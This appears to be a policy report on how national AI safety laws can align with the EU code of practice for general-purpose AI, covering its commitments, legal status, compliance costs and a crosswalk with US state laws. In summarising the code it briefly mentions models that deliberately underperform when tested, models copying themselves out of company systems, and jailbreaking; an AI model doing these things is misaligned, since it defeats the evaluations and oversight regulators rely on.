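# Aligning national AI safety requirements with the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

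## What the EU code requires and who must follow it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code adds detail to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which covers the dangers of the most capable models in a few short paragraphs. Other governments are writing safety requirements for the same few developers, and each must decide whether to copy the EU code, accept compliance with it as sufficient, or write different requirements. That choice depends on what the code requires companies to do and on its legal weight, which is less than many summaries suggest.

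### The AI Act's duties and the code's place in them

Article 2 of the Act covers any "provider" (the company responsible for a model) that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU (annotated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products.

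Article 53 applies to the developers of all general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers must document certain information and give it to authorities and to the firms that build on the model, put a copyright policy in place, and publish a summary of their training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provision, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Article 55*, requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate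 systemic risks at EU level. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not list the risks, name the tests or set a level at which risk becomes unacceptable.

The 2025 code of practice, drawn up under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, contains twelve commitments in three chapters, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Transparency chapter has one commitment, on documentation, and provides a standard form for it. The Copyright chapter also has one, on a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both chapters help developers comply with Article 53 and concern all developers of general-purpose models. The other ten make up the Safety and Security chapter, which covers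 compliance with Article 55. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would ever have to follow it. This is the chapter that matters to other governments, so from here on "the EU code" mostly refers to it.

### What a developer does under the Safety and Security chapter

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full English text. Developers that have signed the code meet their commitments in roughly this order.

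The company first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses, limits and accepts severe risks across all its models. The framework must state when the company will run lighter tests during development, the criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and the safeguards needed at each risk level. For each risk with defined levels, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. It must then review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if something has undermined it, and the review must cover any failures to follow the framework.

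**Risk identification and analysis.** The code requires every developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could arise. They must then gather outside evidence, test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

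The rules on testing are stricter than the rules on estimating. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must treat the missing outside check as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

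For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that may fail, then judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If it judges any of these risks unacceptable, the company may not develop the model further, use it internally or release it. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

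The chapter requires each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. A legislature that copies this part would adopt a procedure with no fixed limit on risk, and two companies could follow it faithfully but accept different levels of risk.

**Safeguards and security.** Safety measures must withstand attempts to break them, such as retraining the model or "jailbreaking" it with crafted prompts. The chapter gives examples of measures, such as filtering training data or opening access in stages, but lets the developer choose. It is far more specific about security. The company must plan for threats from insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of its systems. It must also plan for outside attackers, which the glossary defines as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. An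 appendix specifies 256-bit encryption for stored model parameters. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

**Model report.** A company must give the AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model and how the company trained it, explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Companies must send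 an update on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace the current one.

The company may redact the model report only where national security laws that bind it require this. A government outside the EU that classifies the results of certain weapons-related tests could therefore leave the AI Office with an incomplete report, even though the company is following the code.

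The developer must assign named parts of its organisation to oversee risk, manage it, monitor how it is managed, and check the whole arrangement. The chapter describes one structure that it treats as sufficient, in which a board committee oversees risk and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. An executive with no role in research or products monitors how those risks are managed, and an audit function reports to the board.

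When a model has contributed to serious harm, the developer sends the AI Office a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm, followed by updates and a final report. The developer needs a system in place before an incident to collect the relevant information, because logs of what led up to it may otherwise be lost.

Providers send their framework and model report to the regulator. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and these leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The code offers little help to a government that wants its citizens or researchers to see more.

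Smaller companies may submit less detailed model reports. Developers can also skip outside evaluation and the public summary for any model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model", provided there is no other reason to expect it to pose more risk.

### What signing gains

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, developers of systemic-risk models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Article grants a "presumption of conformity" only for compliance with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Article 53(4) makes the same arrangement for the duties on all general-purpose models. Many descriptions of the code nevertheless state that signing it earns the presumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the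 presumption a strong incentive to sign and explains it as an assumption by regulators that adherence to the code demonstrates compliance with the Act.

Any remaining doubt ended in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act and often goes by the name Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital points to Article 54(2) for the right to rely on a code, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

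A presumption requires the regulator to start by assuming that the company complies. A signatory has only a method of proof that the Commission has already judged adequate, and it must still show that it did what the code requires. The code's own statement of objectives likewise specifies that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

When the European Commission released the code, it promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other developers would have. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office is also ready to treat signatories as acting in good faith and to help them follow the code.

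A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must prove compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". According to the FAQ, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

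### Dates, the 2026 amendments and the signatories

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the code as adequate the day before. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as time for developers to work with the AI Office on meeting them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

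The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as medical devices and recruitment. Press reports of a delayed AI Act refer to those rules. The Omnibus did not change Articles 53 and 55 or their dates, but it did amend Article 56. Under the earlier wording, preserved on SpringLex, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision that puts a law into effect) and give it "general validity within the Union". The amendment removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. A country that wrote the code's text into a statute would give it more legal force than it has in the EU.

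In September 2026, the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still offered the July 2025 version of the code, unchanged. It listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. The list was slightly longer in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 initial signatories for Euronews. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

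### Three ways to bring rules together

Governments have three basic tools for sparing companies duplicate work. To see how they differ, suppose two countries each limit how hot an electric kettle's handle may get.

*Harmonisation* means that two countries adopt the same limit for kettles, or limits so close that one design and one set of tests satisfy both. Each country may still insist on doing its own inspections. *Equivalence* means that one country decides alone to treat any kettle that meets its neighbour's rule as meeting its own. The neighbour doesn't have to do the same. *Mutual recognition* is an agreement that binds both countries and can cover rules, tests or certificates. If it covers only tests, the two limits can stay different, and a laboratory in one country checks kettles against the other country's limit.

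The same distinctions apply to AI models. A second country could require a model report with the same contents as the EU's, which would be harmonisation. It could instead accept the report the developer already wrote for the AI Office, which would be equivalence. Mutual recognition would also require the EU to agree and to accept something in exchange.

### Why start from this text

The chairs of the drafting group, praising their own work, called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. The stronger reason for foreign drafters to start with it is that the text is public and unusually detailed. It gives anyone writing a national rule on model evaluations working definitions of validity, elicitation and independence, and a glossary that took several rounds of consultation to settle.

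Most of the large Western developers have also signed the code. Signing does not prove that a company carries out every measure, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers during the code's first year. Still, these companies have committed to producing a framework and model reports in this format, so a national rule that uses the same format would require documents they should already have. Outside organisations have also begun to build on the text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws primarily on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

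A country could not copy the chapter word for word. A risk counts as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, reports go to an office in the Commission, and one category of reportable incident is a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. A national drafter has to replace each of these with a local equivalent, and each replacement can make the two texts diverge.

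## Estimating what divergent rules cost developers

A company that must follow both a national text and the EU code has extra work wherever the two differ. Arguments for harmonisation usually start from that burden, but most published figures measure the cost of having rules at all. Drafters need to distinguish the two costs, because aligning the texts can reduce the cost of divergence, but reducing the rest would require weaker rules.

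### Which costs come from divergence

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes the administrative costs of complying with a single law, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. It adds opportunity costs, which include what a company's staff and money would have earned elsewhere and what consumers lose when a product never reaches them. When several laws apply at once, it helps to sort costs instead by whether they would disappear if the laws were identical.

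Aligning the rules would not remove the safety work that any serious regime would require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and company frameworks and lists four duties that appear in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. A company that sold its model in only one of the jurisdictions covered would still have to do this work.

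Estimates are very sensitive to what counts as part of this baseline, meaning what companies would have done anyway. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated the cost of the draft AI Act and included the hundreds of thousands of euros that a company spends on setting up a quality management system. Commission staff called this "misleading" and left the sum out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. For frontier developers, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for settling such disputes. It compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily.

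Duplicate paperwork does come from divergence. A second regulator wants the same information in another format, under other definitions and on another calendar.

Divergent rules can also conflict, but less often than it may seem. METR notes that New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. A company can obey both laws, though it has less time to investigate before reporting to New York. A true conflict would arise if one country demanded test results that another had classified.

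Finally, a company may release a model late in one country, or never, because of a separate national process. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 model releases to see how often regulation was the cause. If a separate national procedure holds up the release, accepting another regulator's paperwork may solve the problem, but if the company is waiting because one country's rule is strict, copying that rule elsewhere could spread the delay.

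### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A company sells in the EU and three other markets. If it handles compliance from scratch in each one, it needs 10 units of work per market, or 40 in total. A unit might be a few hundred hours of staff time.

Now suppose the company does the EU work first, and it covers 70 percent of what each of the other markets requires. Each extra market then needs 3 units of new work and 1 unit of mapping, which means finding out which parts of the EU file satisfy the local law. The total is 10 + 3×3 + 3 = 22 units, a saving of 45 percent. If only 30 percent carries over, each extra market needs 7 units of new work and the total is 10 + 3×7 + 3 = 34 units, a saving of 15 percent.

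In general, if there are *N* markets, each costing *C* from scratch, a share *r* of the work carries over and mapping costs *m* per extra market, the total is

*C* + (*N* − 1) × [(1 − *r*) × *C* + *m*].

Reuse pays only when *r* × *C* is larger than *m*. In the example, that means any carry-over above 10 percent.

The starting figure of 40 overstates the benefit of harmonisation, since no sensible company would repeat everything four times. It would test its model for dangerous capabilities once and send the results to all four regulators, whatever they had agreed among themselves. The better comparison is between 34 and 22. The company saves those 12 units, about a third of what it would otherwise spend, when governments bring their texts closer together.

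The estimate should list conflicts and delays separately, because their costs do not grow with the number of hours worked. If the company earns 5 units of profit a month in a market, a two-month delay costs it 10 units, as much as complying there from scratch.

A developer that sells only in its home country has no EU compliance documents to reuse, so it bears the full cost of whatever rules its government adopts. Suppose a national law based on the code would cost it 10 units and a lighter law would cost it 6. The table compares this developer with one that already follows the EU code.

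| National law | Developer that sells only at home | Company already following the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the code, 70% carry-over | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Lighter but different, 30% carry-over | 6 | 4.2 + 1 = 5.2 |
| Lighter, and requiring nothing the code does not | 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Compared with the lighter but different law, the code-based law saves the multi-market company 1.2 units and costs the domestic developer an extra 4. On these numbers, the code-based law lowers the total cost only if there are more than three multi-market companies for every domestic one. The option in the last row is the cheapest for everyone. A country can therefore spare companies duplicate work without copying the whole code, as long as everything it requires is already in the code.

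These estimates leave out the benefits of the rules. A lighter law may also prevent less harm, so a government that looked only at the table would always choose the weakest law.

### What the cost estimates for AI rules measure

There is no good estimate of how much a second or third set of frontier AI rules adds to a developer's cost of complying with the first. Each available figure covers only one regime, and several are based on drafts that later changed.

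The most useful estimate for the EU code is an informed guess by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that a company already taking reasonable steps to manage major risks should need no more than one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to meet the systemic-risk provisions. He said the number could be higher, but not "several dozen", excluding a staffing quota in the draft that would have required far more. His estimate covers the added burden of one regime on a well-prepared company, so it can't be used to work out what a newcomer would spend.

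The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a version of the Act that the European Parliament had proposed, long before the code existed. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000), and documentation and a quality management system (€360,000). These costs come to 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 100 times as many operations, the share falls to 0.07 percent, because the investment grows about 33-fold while the compliance cost grows less than twofold. The burden is therefore proportionally heaviest for the smallest models.

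Those percentages depend heavily on the training cost used as the denominator. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips, which put the cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations at almost €2 billion. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2023 figure of roughly $100 million in training costs for the same amount of computing. The Future Society's estimate of about €1.4 million in compliance costs would be well over 1 percent of that smaller figure. The organisation was also arguing for stricter rules than those under negotiation, and it called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope".

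American estimates mostly count hours. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models report to it every quarter, and it put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2025) puts this at 333 hours each for 15 companies, the most the department expected to cover. Three industry groups objected that the figure was far too low. Rinehart had three language models estimate the first-year hours in the role of a compliance officer, and the estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140.

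*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method to estimate 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of New York's RAISE Act and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the models' estimates were based on a June 2025 version that included regular third-party audits. According to CSIS, the legislature removed required outside evaluation before the governor signed the law.

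Language models' guesses about compliance hours vary fourfold for a single reporting rule, which suggests that they carry little information. Official estimates aren't much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, of 200 official estimates of paperwork burden. One was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. With errors this large in both directions, there is no reason to assume that governments always underestimate.

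Two other figures do not measure what divergent rules cost developers. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promises savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but this total covers a whole package of digital laws and gives no separate figure for the code. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower provisions, rather than costs to developers.

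The AI literature on divergence itself offers mainly qualitative arguments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that are unsure which rules, standards and frameworks apply to them, especially when they operate across borders. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funded the work. The account is plausible, but it provides no figure to use in the model.

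### Evidence from finance and trade

People who want to estimate the cost of divergent rules often borrow a figure from banking. *Patchwork Financial Regulation a $780 Billion Drag on the Economy* (2018) announced a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and Business at OECD, which represents companies. Financial institutions reported spending 5 to 10 percent of annual revenue on the effects of regulation that differs between countries. The sponsors "conservatively inferred" the global total of $780 billion from those answers.

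According to the full report, which appeared in Spanish translation as IFAC's *Falta de armonización normativa* (2019), the survey reached 251 compliance officers, risk managers and senior executives in July and August 2017. They chose a percentage band for their own institution, and nobody audited the answers. The report defines the cost as what an institution incurs when regulation is unclear and information about differing requirements is also hard to obtain, which mixes divergence with bad drafting that can occur in a single country. Both sponsors campaign for closer regulatory alignment and had an interest in a large figure.

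The percentage should not be applied to AI, because a global bank deals with rules on capital, market conduct, accounting and consumer protection in dozens of countries, while frontier developers so far face only a few texts with similar core duties. Two other findings are more useful. The costs that respondents described (extra staff, training, parallel IT systems and outside consultants) make a reasonable checklist for an AI estimate. 76 percent of respondents also said that differences in how supervisors interpret or apply rules were a significant source of inconsistency. If that holds for AI, companies could still face much of the burden even if two countries adopt identical wording.

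Trade economists have better data, though on a different question. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) studied trade in manufactured goods among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. For each industry, Chen and Mattoo recorded when countries harmonised their product standards or signed mutual recognition agreements, then estimated how trade changed, controlling for conditions in the exporting and importing countries. Harmonisation directives raised trade between participating countries by an average of 32 percent in the industries they covered.

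In Chen and Mattoo's explanation, as in the worked example, a manufacturer pays a fixed cost for every distinct standard it has to meet, and harmonisation lets it pay once and sell in several countries. But a stricter common standard also makes each unit more expensive to produce. Imports from other participants rose by 43 percent in countries whose standards were already strict, but by only 29 percent in those that probably had to raise theirs. Exports from developing countries outside the agreement fell. Chen and Mattoo suggest that firms there suffer more from stricter standards and gain less from the larger market. In a later version of the study, *Regionalism in Standards* (2008), they write more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce" outsiders' exports, especially to markets that have tightened their rules.

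When a mutual recognition agreement contained restrictive rules of origin, which reserve its benefits for products made in the participating countries, imports from non-participating countries fell by 38 percent. Trade with non-participating countries grew under agreements without such rules. An AI agreement that accepted test results only for models developed in the participating countries might shut out other developers in the same way.

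Gianluca Orefice and colleagues compared the two approaches using a gravity model, which predicts trade between countries mainly from their size and distance. Both approaches increased trade, but mutual recognition increased it more, which the researchers attributed to countries accepting each other's checks that a product meets the rules. For AI, the nearest equivalent is one regulator accepting an evaluation carried out for another. Like the bankers' complaint about supervisors, this finding suggests that accepting each other's checks may matter as much as adopting the same rules.

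The logic of fixed costs probably applies well to frontier models, since a developer evaluates a model once and then serves millions of users. The percentages do not carry over, because they measure increases in cross-border trade in machinery or electronics, not compliance hours or safety. They are also averages from 1990s manufacturing industries with thousands of producers, and a handful of companies releasing a few models a year can't be expected to follow them.

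### Are these costs too small to matter?

A sceptic who accepts all of this can still argue that frontier developers can afford it. SB 53's heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The highest first-year estimate for RAISE is 2,810 hours, which would cost about $283,000 at the roughly $100 an hour that California's economists used for a lawyer. That is less than 0.06 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company above the threshold, and fifty such laws would cost it less than 3 percent.

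This argument is convincing about financial costs. Duplicate paperwork is unlikely to bankrupt a leading AI company, and a government with a good reason for a local requirement shouldn't drop it merely because a large developer would have to fill in another form.

The better reply is that specialist staff are scarce. A company can hire another lawyer within weeks, but few people know how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and regulators in different countries all want answers from them. Brundage worried that companies would have to rewrite what they already publish "in very slightly different ways", and that the task would fall to employees who should be working on safety. Pointless forms could also damage safety's reputation inside the company. In the IFAC survey, 51 percent of respondents said regulatory divergence had left their institution with less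 to invest in risk management. The figure is self-reported and comes from another industry, but the problem is the same.

Better AI may reduce part of the cost of divergent rules. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including tracking changes in the law, filing transparency reports, corresponding with regulators and running some evaluations. They propose that a law could take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, which would also help start-ups. Rewriting one report in another country's format is an obvious task to automate, but automation can't resolve a conflict between two laws, such as when one government requires a company to publish something that another forbids it to disclose. As paperwork gets cheaper, conflicts and delays will probably make up a larger share of the cost, so a government with limited negotiating time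 should deal with them first.

### Small, domestic and open-weight developers

The argument from revenue also depends on the company being large. In the IFAC survey, institutions with less than $100 million in turnover were twice as likely as larger ones to report very material costs from divergence. The Future Society's calculations show the same pattern for AI models, because much of the compliance cost is fixed.

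Legislators usually protect small firms with thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, neither SB 53 nor the version of RAISE it examined applies to small developers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. When computing was expensive, a threshold like that covered only well-funded companies, but O'Keefe and Frazier point out that falling prices steadily reduce the cost of reaching any fixed amount of computing. In a few years, a country that copies the EU threshold may therefore be regulating domestic developers it never meant to cover. California's vetoed SB 1047 guarded against this by covering only models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost threshold of $100 million.

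A company that offers its model only as an online service can release it in one country and withhold it in another. Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, can forbid use in a country through the licence but cannot stop people there from downloading the weights. Any law that requires work before release can therefore delay an open-weight model everywhere. These developers may also have little revenue from the release to pay for compliance.

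The EU gives these developers some relief. Free and open-source models are exempt from the code's Transparency chapter unless they pose systemic risk, according to a policy brief by the think tank interface. Extending this relief further would reduce safety. The second draft of the code required less testing from developers who released a systemic-risk model openly than from companies offering the same model as a service, although those companies can still change or withdraw the model. Brundage asked whether requiring less testing for open releases was "exactly backwards".

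A government that wants to protect small domestic firms can keep the code's duties and set its own threshold for who must follow them, based on revenue or development cost as well as computing. This is safer than writing different duties for everyone. Companies that operate in several markets can reuse their EU work, and small developers below the threshold have no compliance costs.

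## Comparing national requirements with the EU code

A company can reuse its EU compliance work in another country only where the two sets of rules match. Lawyers check this with a crosswalk, a table that sets each requirement of one text beside its counterpart in the other and marks the gaps. Legislators can use it to see what a bill adds to the EU code, and developers to see which parts of their EU documentation will also satisfy the new law. The earlier cost example assumed that 30 or 70 percent of the work carries over, but a real estimate has to start from a crosswalk.

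### Splitting the texts into single duties

A single legal sentence often contains several duties. Section 22757.12(a) of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. These duties need separate rows because a company could write and publish a framework without complying with it. A row contains more than one duty if a company could satisfy part of it while breaching the rest.

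For each duty, the crosswalk records who owes it, what they must do, when, for whom and with what proof. The example below covers the duty to make the framework available to others. Its EU column draws on Measures 1.3 and 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A signatory with a systemic-risk model | A developer above the computing and revenue thresholds |
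| What | Give access to the full, unredacted framework | Publish the framework, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety |
| When | Within five business days of confirming the framework or an update | Within 30 days of a material change |
| To whom | The AI Office | Anyone who visits the company's website |
| Proof | Version number, date and list of changes | Reasons for the change, an explanation of redactions, and the unredacted text kept for five years |

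Each national entry then gets a mark, which is easiest to assign by considering a company that already follows the EU code. *Same* means that following the code exactly meets the national requirement. *Stricter* means that the company would have to do more to comply with the national law, and *looser* means that it already does more than that law requires. *Missing* means that one text has no counterpart to a requirement in the other, and the table should state which text lacks it. *Conflicting* means that no company can comply with both requirements.

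Many rows need more than one mark. California, for example, is stricter than the EU about who can read the framework but looser about redactions. If the row were marked only "stricter", a compliance officer might assume that the published Californian version would also satisfy the AI Office, but it would not if it contained redactions.

In a crosswalk, "missing" is the easiest mark to get wrong, because another law may impose the duty. The EU code has no registration scheme for developers, but Article 52 of the AI Act requires them to notify the Commission of each model that meets the threshold. CSIS points out that the code also contains little on whistleblowers, partly because a separate EU directive already protects them. A crosswalk should therefore compare all the rules that bind a company in each jurisdiction, even if most of its rows come from one document.

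The table also needs the date of each text. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that a negotiated amendment became law only on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, so a comparison based on the 2025 wording describes a law that never took effect. The crosswalk of company practices by Stelling and colleagues is also out of date, because it follows the sixteen safety commitments in the code's third draft, while the final version of the safety chapter has ten.

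### How much detail to use

In a table comparing national requirements with the EU code, rows that are too broad would match every frontier AI law, since all of them require companies to "manage severe risks". Such a table would be useless to somebody preparing a filing. Rows that follow the exact legal wording would produce almost no matches, because no two legislatures choose the same deadlines and recipients.

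Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, argues for a level in between, based on a comparison of Canadian AI rules. SCITUS is a compliance framework that adapts the voluntary US NIST AI Risk Management Framework to Canada. Etemad collected laws and guidance from the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. For each requirement, he recorded the obligation, what triggers it, who must comply, by when, and how the government enforces it. He sorted the 127 requirements by function and by stage of an AI system's life, and found 23 that overlapped and 2 potential conflicts. One of the resulting controls, "Establish AI Governance Committee", is specific enough to act on and general enough to serve several jurisdictions.

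For frontier AI rules, an equivalent row would be "give the regulator the safety framework". This is the right level of detail for finding work that a company can reuse across countries. The fields still have to hold the details, including each deadline, because a company that knows only that both regulators want the framework may submit it late to one of them.

The Canadian totals of 23 overlapping requirements and 127 requirements overall do not establish that 18 percent overlap. If the 23 are shared duties that each appear in three jurisdictions, they account for 69 of the 127 entries. The totals also depend on how the reader splits sentences into requirements. Etemad counts 47 requirements in the federal directive, but the seven categories he lists for it add up to 57.

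Some of the overlaps also mix duties with advice. British Columbia contributes only principles that nobody enforces, and several entries for Ontario and Quebec are things the law "expected" or "implied". A field for legal force would separate duties from advice. The two listed conflicts are not real conflicts, because one organisation can obey both rules in each case. In the first, federal rules suggest external reviewers while Ontario emphasises internal governance, and an organisation can have both. In the second, Quebec's law is stricter because it covers more systems than the lightest federal tier does.

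Etemad also reports that 15 organisations complying separately with each jurisdiction's rules produced three to five sets of documents that shared 60 to 70 percent of their content. That overlap is close to the optimistic case in the earlier cost example. However, the figure comes from the company that publishes the framework, and it covers organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring and health care. The overlap could be very different for frontier developers.

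A crosswalk, which matches national requirements to the code's row by row, cannot show whether a duty reduces risk or how strictly a regulator will enforce it. A government that reports "90 percent alignment" by counting rows also tells readers very little about the burden of compliance, because an independent evaluation of a model for biological risks may take more work than twenty rows of paperwork.

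### The EU code beside the American laws

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares each state's duties with the EU code. The state entries cover the duties of large developers unless otherwise noted.

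| Duty | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Must include risk tiers, acceptance criteria and forecasts | Looser: describe the approach to ten topics | Looser, but "in detail" | Looser; starts in 2028 |
| Publish the framework | Summary only, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Stricter: the framework itself, with redactions | As California | As California, from 2028 |
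| Send the framework to the regulator | Yes, unredacted | Missing | Missing, but the regulator may add it | Missing |
| Assess a model before release | Full assessment, with standards for testing | Looser: follow the company's own framework | As California | As California |
| Report on a new model | Detailed report to the AI Office | Looser on content, stricter on publication | As California | As California, in machine-readable form |
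| Involve outsiders | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Looser: disclose how far outsiders took part | As California | Same disclosure, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Report on risks from internal use | No separate periodic report | Stricter: normally every three months | As California | As California |
| Report incidents | Yes | Mixed: different events and deadlines | Mixed | Mixed |
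| Register the developer | Missing; the AI Act requires notice of each model | Missing | Stricter: renew every two years | Stricter: renew every year |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, with support from an EU directive | Stricter: anonymous internal channel | Missing | As California |

None of these rows contains a conflict, so a company can obey all four sets of rules. But a company that did only what the EU code requires would break each of the American laws, mainly because it might publish too little.

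Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and, together, a de facto national standard. The table largely supports this. The states share their main definitions almost word for word, and most of the differences concern extra filings. Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements until 2028 but sets no later date for its reports on new models, so from January 2027 a large developer must apparently summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will make little difference to companies that already have a framework for California.

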